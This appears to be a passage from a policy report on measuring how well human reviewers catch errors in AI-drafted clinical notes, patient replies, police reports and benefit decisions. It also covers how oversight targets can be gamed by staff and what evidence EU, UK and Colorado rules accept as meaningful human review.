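In a real clinic, staff can ignore an AI draft and write their own reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions. But the system wrote drafts even for the 80% of messages that received no reply, so the low rate of use doesn't mean staff read and rejected the rest.

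Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports an analysis of over 146,000 primary care conversations. The drafts often missed clinical context, which further suggests that they need editing.

Choosing which drafts to use is a form of review. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare 132 drafts that staff had used with 1,438 they had discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each and the discarded ones 0.69. Staff seem to have been good at avoiding obvious faults, such as incomplete answers or another patient's data. But some subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Failure to escalate the patient's care, for example, was 1.1 percentage points more common, though that is one or two of the 132 drafts and may be chance.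 Staff may also have fixed some of these errors before replying, since the checker examined the drafts and not the replies they sent.

### What remains in a signed medical note?

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which a clinician then edits and signs. Sorin and Klang criticise evaluations for concentrating on the draft. They want researchers to follow errors into the signed note and beyond, because another doctor may copy a wrong dose into a later medication list.

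The drafts contain errors for clinicians to catch. *One note in three* examined 565 drafts that three commercial scribes produced in summer 2026, and confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of them. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination, which could not have taken place. However, the result depended heavily on how strictly the checkers judged possible errors. In a sample, an AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A comparison of drafts with signed notes therefore needs to apply the same standard to both, because a change of standard could be mistaken for good or bad reviewing by clinicians.

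Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, measured both errors and edits during a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They judged that 5.3% of these contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In separate data on 960 notes, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

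The pilot didn't establish how many serious errors remained in the final notes. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered patients' records unedited with a serious error. That number would be lower if doctors mostly left good drafts alone, but edited notes could also have kept serious errors. The scribe's 2024 error rate is now mainly of historical interest.

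*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which six emergency doctors in Seoul each edited the same 50 AI drafts. One draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced one kept it. The retained error rate was therefore 17%, but with one error and six doctors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

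Editing also had costs. Three other doctors rated the notes without knowing which were which:

| Average rating out of 5 | Written without AI | AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

The editors made the drafts more concise but slightly less correct and complete. They may have removed useful details or added mistakes. The differences are small, and agreement between raters on correctness was low, but these results are a reason to count the errors that reviewers add.

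According to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found AI scribes' mistakes in drug names and diagnoses in patients' National Health Service records. Review therefore misses some errors, but this finding doesn't establish how often.

Checking a scribe's note takes more judgment than checking a transcript. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, explains that a transcript only has to be faithful to what was spoken, while writing the clinical record requires deciding what is relevant and what can safely be left out. A reviewer therefore has to consider what is missing as well as what is wrong.

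Outside medicine, participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues retained 61% of silent defects. The retention rate probably varies a great deal with the task and the errors.

### Sorting edits by meaning and severity

Evaluators can learn more from edits by classifying what each one changed. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, used software to find every added, deleted or replaced word in 200 AI-drafted notes. They grouped the changes into 713 passages of one or more sentences, and eight coders labelled each passage with whichever of 11 codes applied. Tests and procedures featured in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%. Changes to terminology and style were much less common.

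An edit to medication may still be harmless. The doctor may have corrected a false dose, added a detail or introduced a new mistake, and Guo, Hu and colleagues did not check which version was right. Their categories can be combined with those in *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which classifies clinical edits by purpose:

| Purpose of edit | Example | Was the draft wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | "echocardiogram" becomes "electrocardiogram" | Yes, if the source supports the change |
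| Fill an omission | Add a missing allergy | Yes, if the reader needs the information |
| Be more specific | "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Perhaps only vague |
| Condense | Remove an irrelevant detail | Usually not |
| Change certainty | "due to" becomes "likely due to" | Yes, if the evidence is weak |
| Change style | "right arm" becomes "R arm" | No |

Some edits add information that the AI never had. A doctor might examine a rash in silence and then type the findings into the note. *Actionable Feedback* estimates that about 46% of notes from 30,000 consultations contained "ungrounded" edits, apparently meaning edits that the AI's source material did not support. The estimate relies on one expert's check of only 20 notes, but it suggests that counting every addition as an AI error would overstate how often the AI was wrong.

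Evaluators should rate severity separately from purpose. Taylor and colleagues rated errors from 0 to 5 by the harm they could do if they stayed in the note. An irrelevant detail about using a computer scored 1, recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's scored 2, and an improper dose in the treatment plan scored 4. A benefits office could write its own examples, with a spelling mistake near the bottom of the scale and a wrong appeal deadline near the top. At least two people should rate each error, because even purpose is hard to agree on; the coders' average kappa in the study by Guo, Hu and colleagues was only 0.57.

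Raw edit rates also need a human baseline. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors revising summaries of hospital stays to meet a quality standard changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text written by other doctors. A manager who saw only the first figure might think the AI did badly.

How much clinicians edit also depends on personal habit. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians differed more in their editing than their specialties could explain. A low edit rate may therefore be a reason to check a clinician's work, but it is poor evidence of carelessness.

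### Checking drafts that nobody edited

Guo, Hu and colleagues studied a sample of notes that had all been edited. That makes sense for studying edits, but an evaluator who wants to measure missed errors must also check drafts that reviewers left unchanged.

Suppose the benefits office sends 1,000 AI-drafted letters after reviewers edit 600 and leave 400 unchanged. Experts compare 100 edited and 100 unchanged letters with the claimants' files, without knowing which were edited. For simplicity, no draft has more than one serious error, and reviewers add none.

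| | Edited | Unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 600 | 400 |
| Letters checked | 100 | 100 |
| Serious errors in the checked drafts | 25 | 10 |
| Serious errors in the checked final letters | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated errors in all the drafts | 150 | 40 |
| Estimated errors in all the final letters | 60 | 40 |

Reviewers corrected 90 of an estimated 190 errors, or 47%. An evaluator who looked only at edited letters would have estimated 60%. Reviewers tended to edit the worse drafts, but after editing, those letters were just as likely as the unedited ones to contain a serious error, so the office has no reason to assume that an edited letter is safe. With 100 letters of each kind, the true share with a serious error could plausibly be from about 5% to 17% in either group.

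The experts should read the file and list what the letter ought to contain before seeing any version of it. Otherwise, they may miss the same omissions as the reviewers.

### How a draft can shape the conclusion

A reviewer can rewrite every sentence of a draft and keep its conclusion. Suppose an AI system drafts a report on whether a claimant faces serious hardship. The draft opens with the claimant's savings, leaves out a disability and concludes that there is no serious hardship. The reviewer rewrites the report in their own words, but works from the facts in the draft and reaches the same conclusion. The edit rate might be 90%, even though the draft determined the conclusion.

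The experiment in Seoul gives some evidence of this kind of influence. The doctors wrote their own notes on the same 50 cases at least an hour before they edited the AI drafts. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlapping wording, Song and colleagues scored the edited notes 0.83 against the AI drafts and 0.69 against the doctors' own notes. The edited notes were also closer in meaning to the AI drafts, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.93 for the doctors' own notes. For one of the six doctors, the edited notes were about equally close to both.

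Some of this similarity is harmless, since there is little point in retyping a good draft. The tool also didn't write the main diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether a draft would have changed that diagnosis.

Clinicians change some conclusions in AI drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. In one note from the study by Guo, Hu and colleagues, a clinician changed a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. But edited passages can't show how many overconfident statements clinicians accepted.

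An office can test whether drafts influence reviewers' conclusions the same way it would test for deference to a recommendation, by giving two groups of reviewers the same test file with drafts that reach opposite conclusions. A third group that writes without a draft would show how far each draft moved reviewers from what they would have concluded on their own. Evaluators should compare the groups' conclusions and the facts they cite, regardless of how much wording the reviewers changed.

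### Why keep the first draft?

All of these comparisons require a copy of the AI's draft from before the reviewer edited it. If the final version contains a false statement, for example, that copy shows whether the AI wrote it or the reviewer added it.

The question is particularly important for police reports, which can affect whether someone goes to prison. EFF argues that Axon's Draft One obscures which parts of a report came from the AI, making it hard to tell whether an officer is lying about who wrote them.

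California passed a law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, in October 2025. According to AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, police agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. A California Legislature analysis defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by AI". The law also requires:

- a statement in the report that AI helped write it, along with the name of each program used
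- the officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true, as set out in GovBuddy's *SB 524*
- a record of who used AI to create the report and which video or audio footage it drew on, according to the California State Senate.

EFF, which supported the law, also mentions Utah among the states legislating on these tools.

Officers who sign a report claim to have reviewed it. An auditor could check these claims by comparing a random sample of reports with their drafts and the footage, and counting the errors that officers corrected, kept and added.

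The California law's definition of a first draft may leave a gap, because it seems to require an agency to keep only the first draft even if the officer discards it and asks the software for another. An auditor could then mistake the AI's changes in the second draft for the officer's edits. An agency that wants to measure review should save every draft the AI produces, before Draft One inserts any test errors, and record the time and software version for each. It should also restrict access to the drafts, because they will still contain any false accusation that an officer removed from the report. The law does not count a first draft as the officer's statement.

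## What happens when oversight measures become targets?

An office that measures its reviewers' override rates, review times and edit rates may be tempted to set targets for these numbers. Reviewers then have a reason to change the numbers, and there are usually easier ways to do that than reviewing cases well.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, at a conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The subject was monetary targeting, in which a government tries to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. Goodhart suggested that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", an idea that became known as Goodhart's law.

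*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) also quotes a related law by the American psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell held that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His law goes beyond Goodhart's, which is about a measure losing its meaning, by adding that the work itself can get worse.

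Campbell's evidence was mostly anecdotal, and it came from other workplaces. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, ineffective interviews. When a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, the contractors taught the answers to questions on it. There seem to be no direct studies of how an override quota or a minimum review time affects people who review algorithms. Calculations for the benefits office can show what reviewers could do under a target, but not how many would do it.

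### Meeting a target without better review

Group B could meet a 4% override quota by continuing to pick cases at random. Careful reviewers may have to do the same if the algorithm improves. Suppose an update reduces the number of wrong recommendations from 500 to 200. If Group A's skill stayed the same, it would make about 223 overrides, correcting 120 errors and introducing 103, which leaves 183 wrong decisions. To reach the quota of 400, it would need 177 more overrides. If reviewers chose these at random, nearly all would be mistakes, and the office would end up with about 357 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if no one reviewed the recommendations.

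Reviewers who want to avoid harming anyone could change some payments by £1 instead, if the office counts every change as an override.

A minimum review time is even easier to meet, because a reviewer can glance at a file and wait. If reviewers waited an average of two minutes in 5,000 cases, they would waste about 167 hours and make the same decisions as before. The office would also lose the most useful evidence in its logs. A 40-second review of a long file shows that nobody read it properly, but with a three-minute minimum, the same glance would look like any other review. An evaluator might still notice a suspicious number of reviews that end just after three minutes.

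Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure "metric manipulation", in which someone changes the measure directly and breaks its link to the goal. Edit targets can be manipulated in the same way. A reviewer who has to change 5% of a 200-word letter can swap ten words, replacing "assist" with "help" and "because" with "as", and leave the wrong appeal deadline in place. Each unnecessary edit could also introduce a mistake.

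If the office rewards reviewers only for catching planted errors, they can raise their scores by overriding anything slightly suspicious. If Group A lowered its criterion to 0, it would catch 90% of planted errors instead of 60%, but its wrong decisions in ordinary work would rise from 300 to about 1,000. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the tests, as airport screeners may have done with images they saw repeatedly.

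A test for deference may require a reviewer to record a first decision before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. The reviewer can guess the recommendation and enter that. The first and final decisions will then usually match, and the office will see little sign of deference.

A badly chosen target can also reward managers for using a worse algorithm. Suppose the office rewarded them for net errors prevented. If the algorithm made 1,000 wrong recommendations instead of 500, Group A's net errors prevented would rise from 200 to about 505, but wrong decisions after review would also rise, from 300 to about 495.

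Scores can mislead even when nobody games them, because a reviewer who catches all five planted errors in a test may just be lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which choosing the highest scores on an imperfect measure also selects for luck. A longer test reduces the problem but can't remove it.

### The nH Predict target

A well-documented example of a target based on an algorithm's output is in American health insurance. NaviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing home stays for people with private Medicare plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with others in a database of six million and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, explain that case managers assemble the medical records, run the algorithm, and decide whether to press for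 more care or recommend that payment stop. A physician makes the final decision to refuse payment.

Internal documents obtained by the reporters show that in 2022 case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023 the company tightened this to less than 1%. The target covered a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

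This leaves little room for judgment. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his 80s whom the algorithm allotted 17 days. If all 27 had been allotted 17 days, they would have had fewer than five extra days between them. A patient who caught pneumonia and needed another ten days would have put the case manager over the target unless others left early. The 2023 figure also included short stays, so a patient who quickly went back to hospital would apparently have helped the case manager meet it.

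Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they risked discipline for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. They said that when they dared to ask to extend a stay, the company usually refused. Amber Lynch, whom the company fired in 2023, said it was for missing performance goals, including this target, and for late paperwork.

UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used the tool, or encouraged employees to use it, to deny care. It said medical directors made adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson added that supervisors would look at the possible reasons if case managers missed the target, and that the company didn't apply it to the care of individual patients. The spokesperson did not deny that the target existed,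 so the dispute is about how the company used it.

Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth Group. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company argued that its care coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can approve care but can't deny it. It said that only physicians deny care and that they don't rely on nH Predict. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the judge found documents about the coordinators "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce records of their evaluation, pay and discipline. The judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage. The case was still in pretrial in September 2026, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert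 disclosures to October.

The company's argument leaves out the coordinators' power to approve. A coordinator who would otherwise approve another week might instead refer the case to a physician if that week would break the target. The target could then put more patients at risk of losing coverage, even if every physician ignored the algorithm.

The measured evidence of the target's effect is much weaker than the testimony. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer started using the contractor and the algorithm together, and the reported targets date from 2022 and 2023, so this increase doesn't measure the targets' effect. A company presentation that tracked some case managers month by month shows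 that they stayed within the 1% target early in 2023 but went over it in the summer, so the pressure did not produce complete compliance.

The target also makes the algorithm harder to evaluate. A close match between predicted and actual stays would normally suggest that the predictions were accurate, but when staff are responsible for producing the match, it may only mean that they followed instructions. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth has published no scientific studies of how nH Predict performs in practice.

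### Agreement and disagreement targets

Case managers at naviHealth met their target by keeping patients' stays close to the algorithm's prediction. Reviewers with an override quota have the opposite incentive, to override the algorithm even when it is right.

Suppose the benefits office allowed reviewers to override no more than 1% of recommendations. Group A could then make only 100 overrides. Even if every one corrected an error, 400 wrong decisions would remain, compared with 300 without the limit. If reviewers responded by accepting everything, there would be 500, the same as with no review. A disagreement quota can do more damage, because reviewers who override at random add errors of their own, as in Group B, where 860 decisions were wrong.

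The damage from an agreement target is harder to find than the damage from an override target. An expert can check an override made to meet a target, but an objection that a reviewer never raised leaves no record. Random overrides affect all kinds of claimants, while an algorithm may repeatedly make the same mistake about people with an unusual immigration status. Developers also lose the overrides that might have alerted them to the fault.

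A court can still reasonably want fewer overrides. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But limiting every judge's overrides would also restrain the 10% who did better. A better approach would be to find out which kinds of override tend to fail and tell judges.

### Scoring moderators against a second checker

Content moderation has long had a version of this problem. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association, describes two ways to score moderators' decisions. A colleague or a dedicated quality team can recheck a sample, or the platform can send cases with known answers through the normal process. The guide notes that these test cases are hard to disguise when moderators need to see a user's history.

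Employers use such scores to judge individuals. Harver's *World's First Content Moderator Assessment For $7.5B Content Moderation Services Market*, an advertisement for a recruitment test, mentions a study of 245 moderators at an outsourcing company. The company measured their performance by accuracy, as judged by quality assurance, and average handling time.

When moderators are scored against a second checker's answers, "accuracy" means agreement with that checker. Suppose a moderator and a checker each judge 90% of posts correctly on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 82% of the time. If the moderator improves to 95%, the score rises to only 86%. A moderator who learned to give the same answer as the checker every time would score 100% while being right 90% of the time. If the checker always removes posts that quote a slur to criticise it, a moderator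 who correctly keeps them would lose points.

Checkers may also disagree with one another. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) demonstrate this in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, using synthetic data in which three reviewers answered questions about 1,528 products. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another. With agreement as low as 0.09, a person's score would depend largely on who checked their work.

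Neither the TSPA guide nor the paper by Yang and colleagues measures how often moderators learn to predict their checkers, so the concern is inferred from their incentive to do so. A platform could test for this by sending the same decisions to a moderator's usual checker and to one the moderator has never worked with. If the moderator's agreement with the usual checker rose over several months but agreement with the other checker did not, the moderator would probably be learning the usual checker's habits instead of the rules.

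Moderators' answers can also influence checkers who see them before giving their own. Yang and colleagues propose randomly hiding earlier answers from some reviewers. Where an experiment isn't possible, they suggest difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose one team starts hiding moderators' answers from its checkers and agreement falls from 94% to 86%, while agreement in a team that changes nothing falls from 94% to 93%. Hiding the answers is then estimated to lower agreement by seven percentage points, assuming the teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

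### Making measures harder to game

An obvious remedy for indiscriminate overriding is to include correct cases in the test and subtract points for overriding them. This can fail if the office weights both mistakes equally. The table shows Group A's expected results on 50 planted errors and 50 matched correct cases:

| | Usual criterion | Criterion lowered to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 30 | 45 |
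| Correct cases overridden | 0.5 | 5 |
| Score with equal weights | 29.5 | 40 |
| Score weighted to match ordinary work | About 200 | About −500 |

With equal weights, reviewers still gain by overriding too much, because half the test cases are wrong, compared with only 5% of real recommendations. In ordinary work, each planted error represents ten wrong recommendations and each correct test case represents 190 right ones. With those weights, reviewers would lose by overriding too much, but individual scores would be very unstable, because a reviewer as good as Group A has about a 40% chance of overriding at least one of the 50 correct cases, and each such override lowers the score by 190 points. The office could score groups on *d′* instead, which is the same in both columns, so reviewers would gain nothing by changing their criterion.

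Replacing planted cases regularly makes them harder for reviewers to memorise. If each case takes two hours to build and check, replacing 100 cases twice a year takes 400 hours a year. Changing the cases also makes results harder to compare over time, as with covert tests at airports. A reasonable compromise is to retire a case once reviewers have discussed it at a debrief and keep using the others with reviewers who haven't seen them.

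Rechecking a random sample of real cases is probably the hardest measure to game, since reviewers can't tell which decisions experts will examine. It takes a lot of expert time, and reviewers could still learn a particular expert's preferences. Rotating the experts and giving them written standards would reduce that risk.

Some measures should stay out of individual appraisals. Campbell urged researchers to evaluate programmes instead of people, partly because staff can sabotage an evaluation that threatens their careers. Override rates, review times and edit rates are useful for finding problems, but they are so easy for reviewers to change that an office should avoid attaching bonuses or penalties to them. A careless reviewer may then escape notice for longer, but the office can still investigate a person when there is specific evidence, such as a refusal recorded before anyone opened the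 file.

If an office still wants to set a target, it should first introduce it in randomly chosen teams and have experts compare those teams' wrong decisions with those of the other teams. That would provide the direct evidence now missing, although an office with few teams might detect only a large effect.

It also matters who runs the audit. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing cases has a reason to choose easy tests and excuse missed errors. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that contractors were teaching the test. Independent auditors cost more and may understand the work less well, so they need access to files and advice from experienced reviewers. They also need some influence over workloads because, as TSPA points out, inspections can detect quality problems but can't solve them. An auditor who finds that reviewers have 72 seconds per case can do little if only the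 manager responsible for clearing the queue can change that.

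## What evidence do regulators and auditors accept?

Most laws on human oversight require evidence that reviewers were able to catch errors, and some also require evidence that they examined the case. Very few require evidence that reviewers actually catch errors, so an organisation can often satisfy a regulator without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These systems include many of those used in public administration, hiring and credit scoring. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Amendments in 2026 kept this wording but delayed its application to stand-alone high-risk systems,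 including those used for public benefits, until 2 December 2027.

Almost all of this concerns the conditions reviewers work under. A developer can demonstrate a clear manual and a working override button without showing that anyone uses them well, since reviewers with the same manual and button could catch 60% of errors or 4%. The article requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it sets no measure of success.

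Compliance with the requirement to stay aware of automation bias is especially hard to demonstrate. An office can easily record that its reviewers attended a talk on the subject, but it would have to test them to find out whether they now resist wrong recommendations.

The article requires a specific act of review only for some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. If the second person copies the first, the pair will miss 40%. The record would show two signatures in either case, so an auditor should check whether the second person could see the first one's answer.

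Technical standards could make Article 14 more precise, but in their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues described the relevant European and international standards as still under development.

### More than a token gesture

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can't avoid the restriction just by having someone sign off on each decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

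The guidelines call for evidence of both the conditions for oversight (the reviewer's authority and competence) and the reviewer's conduct (considering the data). They aren't binding, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR, so an organisation would be unwise to ignore them.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the GDPR to human review in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its platform. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court wasn't persuaded that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

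The ruling shows that a company may have to prove its account of human review in court. But it doesn't establish how much review would have been enough, and the court based its decision on evidence about particular drivers. An organisation whose reviewers read every file but rarely disagree with the algorithm can't tell from this case whether its own review would pass.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

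The EDPS checklist, written for EU institutions, contains the most direct requests for evidence of results, but it has no legal force. Organisations can use it to assess how mature their oversight is. The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance test, so completing it doesn't prove that an organisation has obeyed the law.

Many of its items concern conditions, such as a maximum workload per shift and the right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Others call for measurements:

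- indicators such as the error detection rate and how often reviewers override
- the effect of oversight on the quality of decisions
- regular tests of how people decide without the system's help
- simulated anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond
- audits of a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes
- rates of agreement between people who check the same decisions.

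The checklist has no pass marks, so an office could tick the box for having an error detection indicator even if the indicator showed that its reviewers caught only 4% of errors. The checklist would be more useful if it also recorded each result and the number of cases it is based on.

Tests without the system's help show whether reviewers can still judge a case themselves, but not how they respond when the system gives them a wrong recommendation. The simulated anomalies are better evidence of that, provided they resemble the system's real mistakes.

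Override rates are hard to interpret, whether high or low. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is probably unfit for use. A high override rate could therefore be evidence of active reviewers, a bad algorithm, or both.

The suggested 10% sample would be large for the benefits office, at 1,000 of its 10,000 cases. About 50 of those would have wrong recommendations. If reviewers had caught 30 of the 50, the estimate of *h* would be 60%, with a plausible range of 46% to 72%. The office's earlier audit was almost as precise with only 580 cases. Both approaches require experts to reread the claimants' files, because the logs show what reviewers did but not whether they were right.

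### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's new rules on automated decisions are much more specific about evidence. They implement *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. Technology does this only if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

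Colorado presumes that a tool's score, rank, classification or recommendation about someone influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during that decision. The organisation can rebut this with evidence. Without the presumption, companies could easily claim that a score had no influence because a person made the final decision. Staney quotes the adopted text in a newsletter for recruiters, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026).

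In one example from Colorado's rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. Colorado still presumes that the scores influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

Staney lists five kinds of evidence that can help to rebut the presumption. They prove different things:

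| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis of other substantial information | The reviewer had other grounds for the decision | Whether the output changed how they weighed those grounds |
| Enough time for the analysis | A proper review was possible | Whether it happened |
| Authority to conduct an independent review | The reviewer was allowed to disagree | Whether managers discouraged it |
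| Expertise in the subject | The reviewer could judge this kind of case | Whether they could spot this algorithm's mistakes |
| A decision that conflicts with the output | The reviewer didn't simply adopt the output | Whether the decision was right |

Evidence about a reviewer's time and authority is more useful for disproving a claim of independent review than for supporting one. If a reviewer decided 400 cases in a day, it isn't believable that they analysed each one, regardless of any written policy. Having 20 minutes per case would have given them time to analyse the file, but it doesn't show that they did.

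A decision against the algorithm's output doesn't prove that the reviewer judged the case independently, although it looks like the clearest sign of that. Group B made 400 such decisions at random. The output can also influence a reviewer who rejects it. Suppose a reviewer would have awarded £300 a month, but sees that the algorithm recommends £400 and settles on £390. The award differs from the recommendation, but the recommendation raised it by £90.

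Independent analysis is the most important item on the list, but it does not prove that the output had no effect. Groups C and D judged every case from the files first and still changed their decision to match the algorithm in 160 of 1,000 cases. A record of what they read would not show which 160 cases these were.

The presumption determines only whether the law covers the use of the tool. An employer who fails to rebut it must give the person certain notices and rights, but hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Rebutting it doesn't show that the decision was fair or correct. None of the five kinds of evidence measures how many errors reviewers catch.

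### What the August draft would have accepted

An earlier version of the rules listed a more direct kind of proof. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two alternative standards for comment.

Under Standard 1, an output fell outside the law only if its effect on the decision was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An output with a greater effect was covered even if other factors had influenced the decision more. An organisation could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer had recorded an independent judgment before the output became available, or had never looked at the output.

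Under Standard 2, the law did not cover an output that wasn't a "substantial factor". As evidence, the organisation could point to other information that played a significantly larger part, and to a reviewer with the authority and expertise to analyse it. The standard did not list a judgment recorded in advance as evidence.

According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), organisations would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy, given how they use these tools today. The benefits office, for example, would probably fail Standard 1. Seeing the recommendation raised reviewers' agreement with the algorithm from 80% to 96%, so the tool changed about one decision in six, which is more than a trifling effect. Under Standard 2, the office could still argue that the claimants' files played a much larger part than the tool.

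The department chose Standard 2 for its October draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the choice in a letter by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The adopted evidence that Staney describes also leaves out a judgment that the reviewer records and locks in advance. This seems a step backwards, because such a judgment is the only item in either draft that shows what the reviewer would have decided alone. An organisation can presumably still submit one as proof of independent analysis, but it has less reason to start collecting them.

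### Does the presumption punish accurate reviewers?

Crenshaw objected to another part of the October draft, which presumed influence when the decision was consistent with the output. This presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who had reached the same conclusion independently. In Crenshaw's view, it confuses correlation with causation and gives companies less reason to pay for human review.

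The point about causation is correct. At the benefits office, the recommendation would account for only about 17% to 21% of the decisions that matched it. In the rest, reviewers would have reached the same decision without it.

A presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence. A rejected job applicant can't see the employer's logs or find out what the recruiter read, while the employer can record this information as the decision is made. Putting the burden on the employer is reasonable, as long as a careful reviewer can meet it without an enormous amount of paperwork.

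The adopted rules seem to have dropped the condition that Crenshaw criticised, though not in the way the Chamber wanted. The presumption now appears to apply whenever the organisation reviewed the output, whether or not the decision matched it. An organisation that disagreed with the output no longer avoids the presumption, but it can use the disagreement to rebut it. This fits the £390 example better, since the reviewer there rejected the recommendation but was still influenced by it.

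### Review at the claimant's request

If a covered tool influences a decision that goes against someone in Colorado, that person can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, have enough information to understand the output and its limitations, and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw understates the statute by describing it as requiring only the training and the authority to override.

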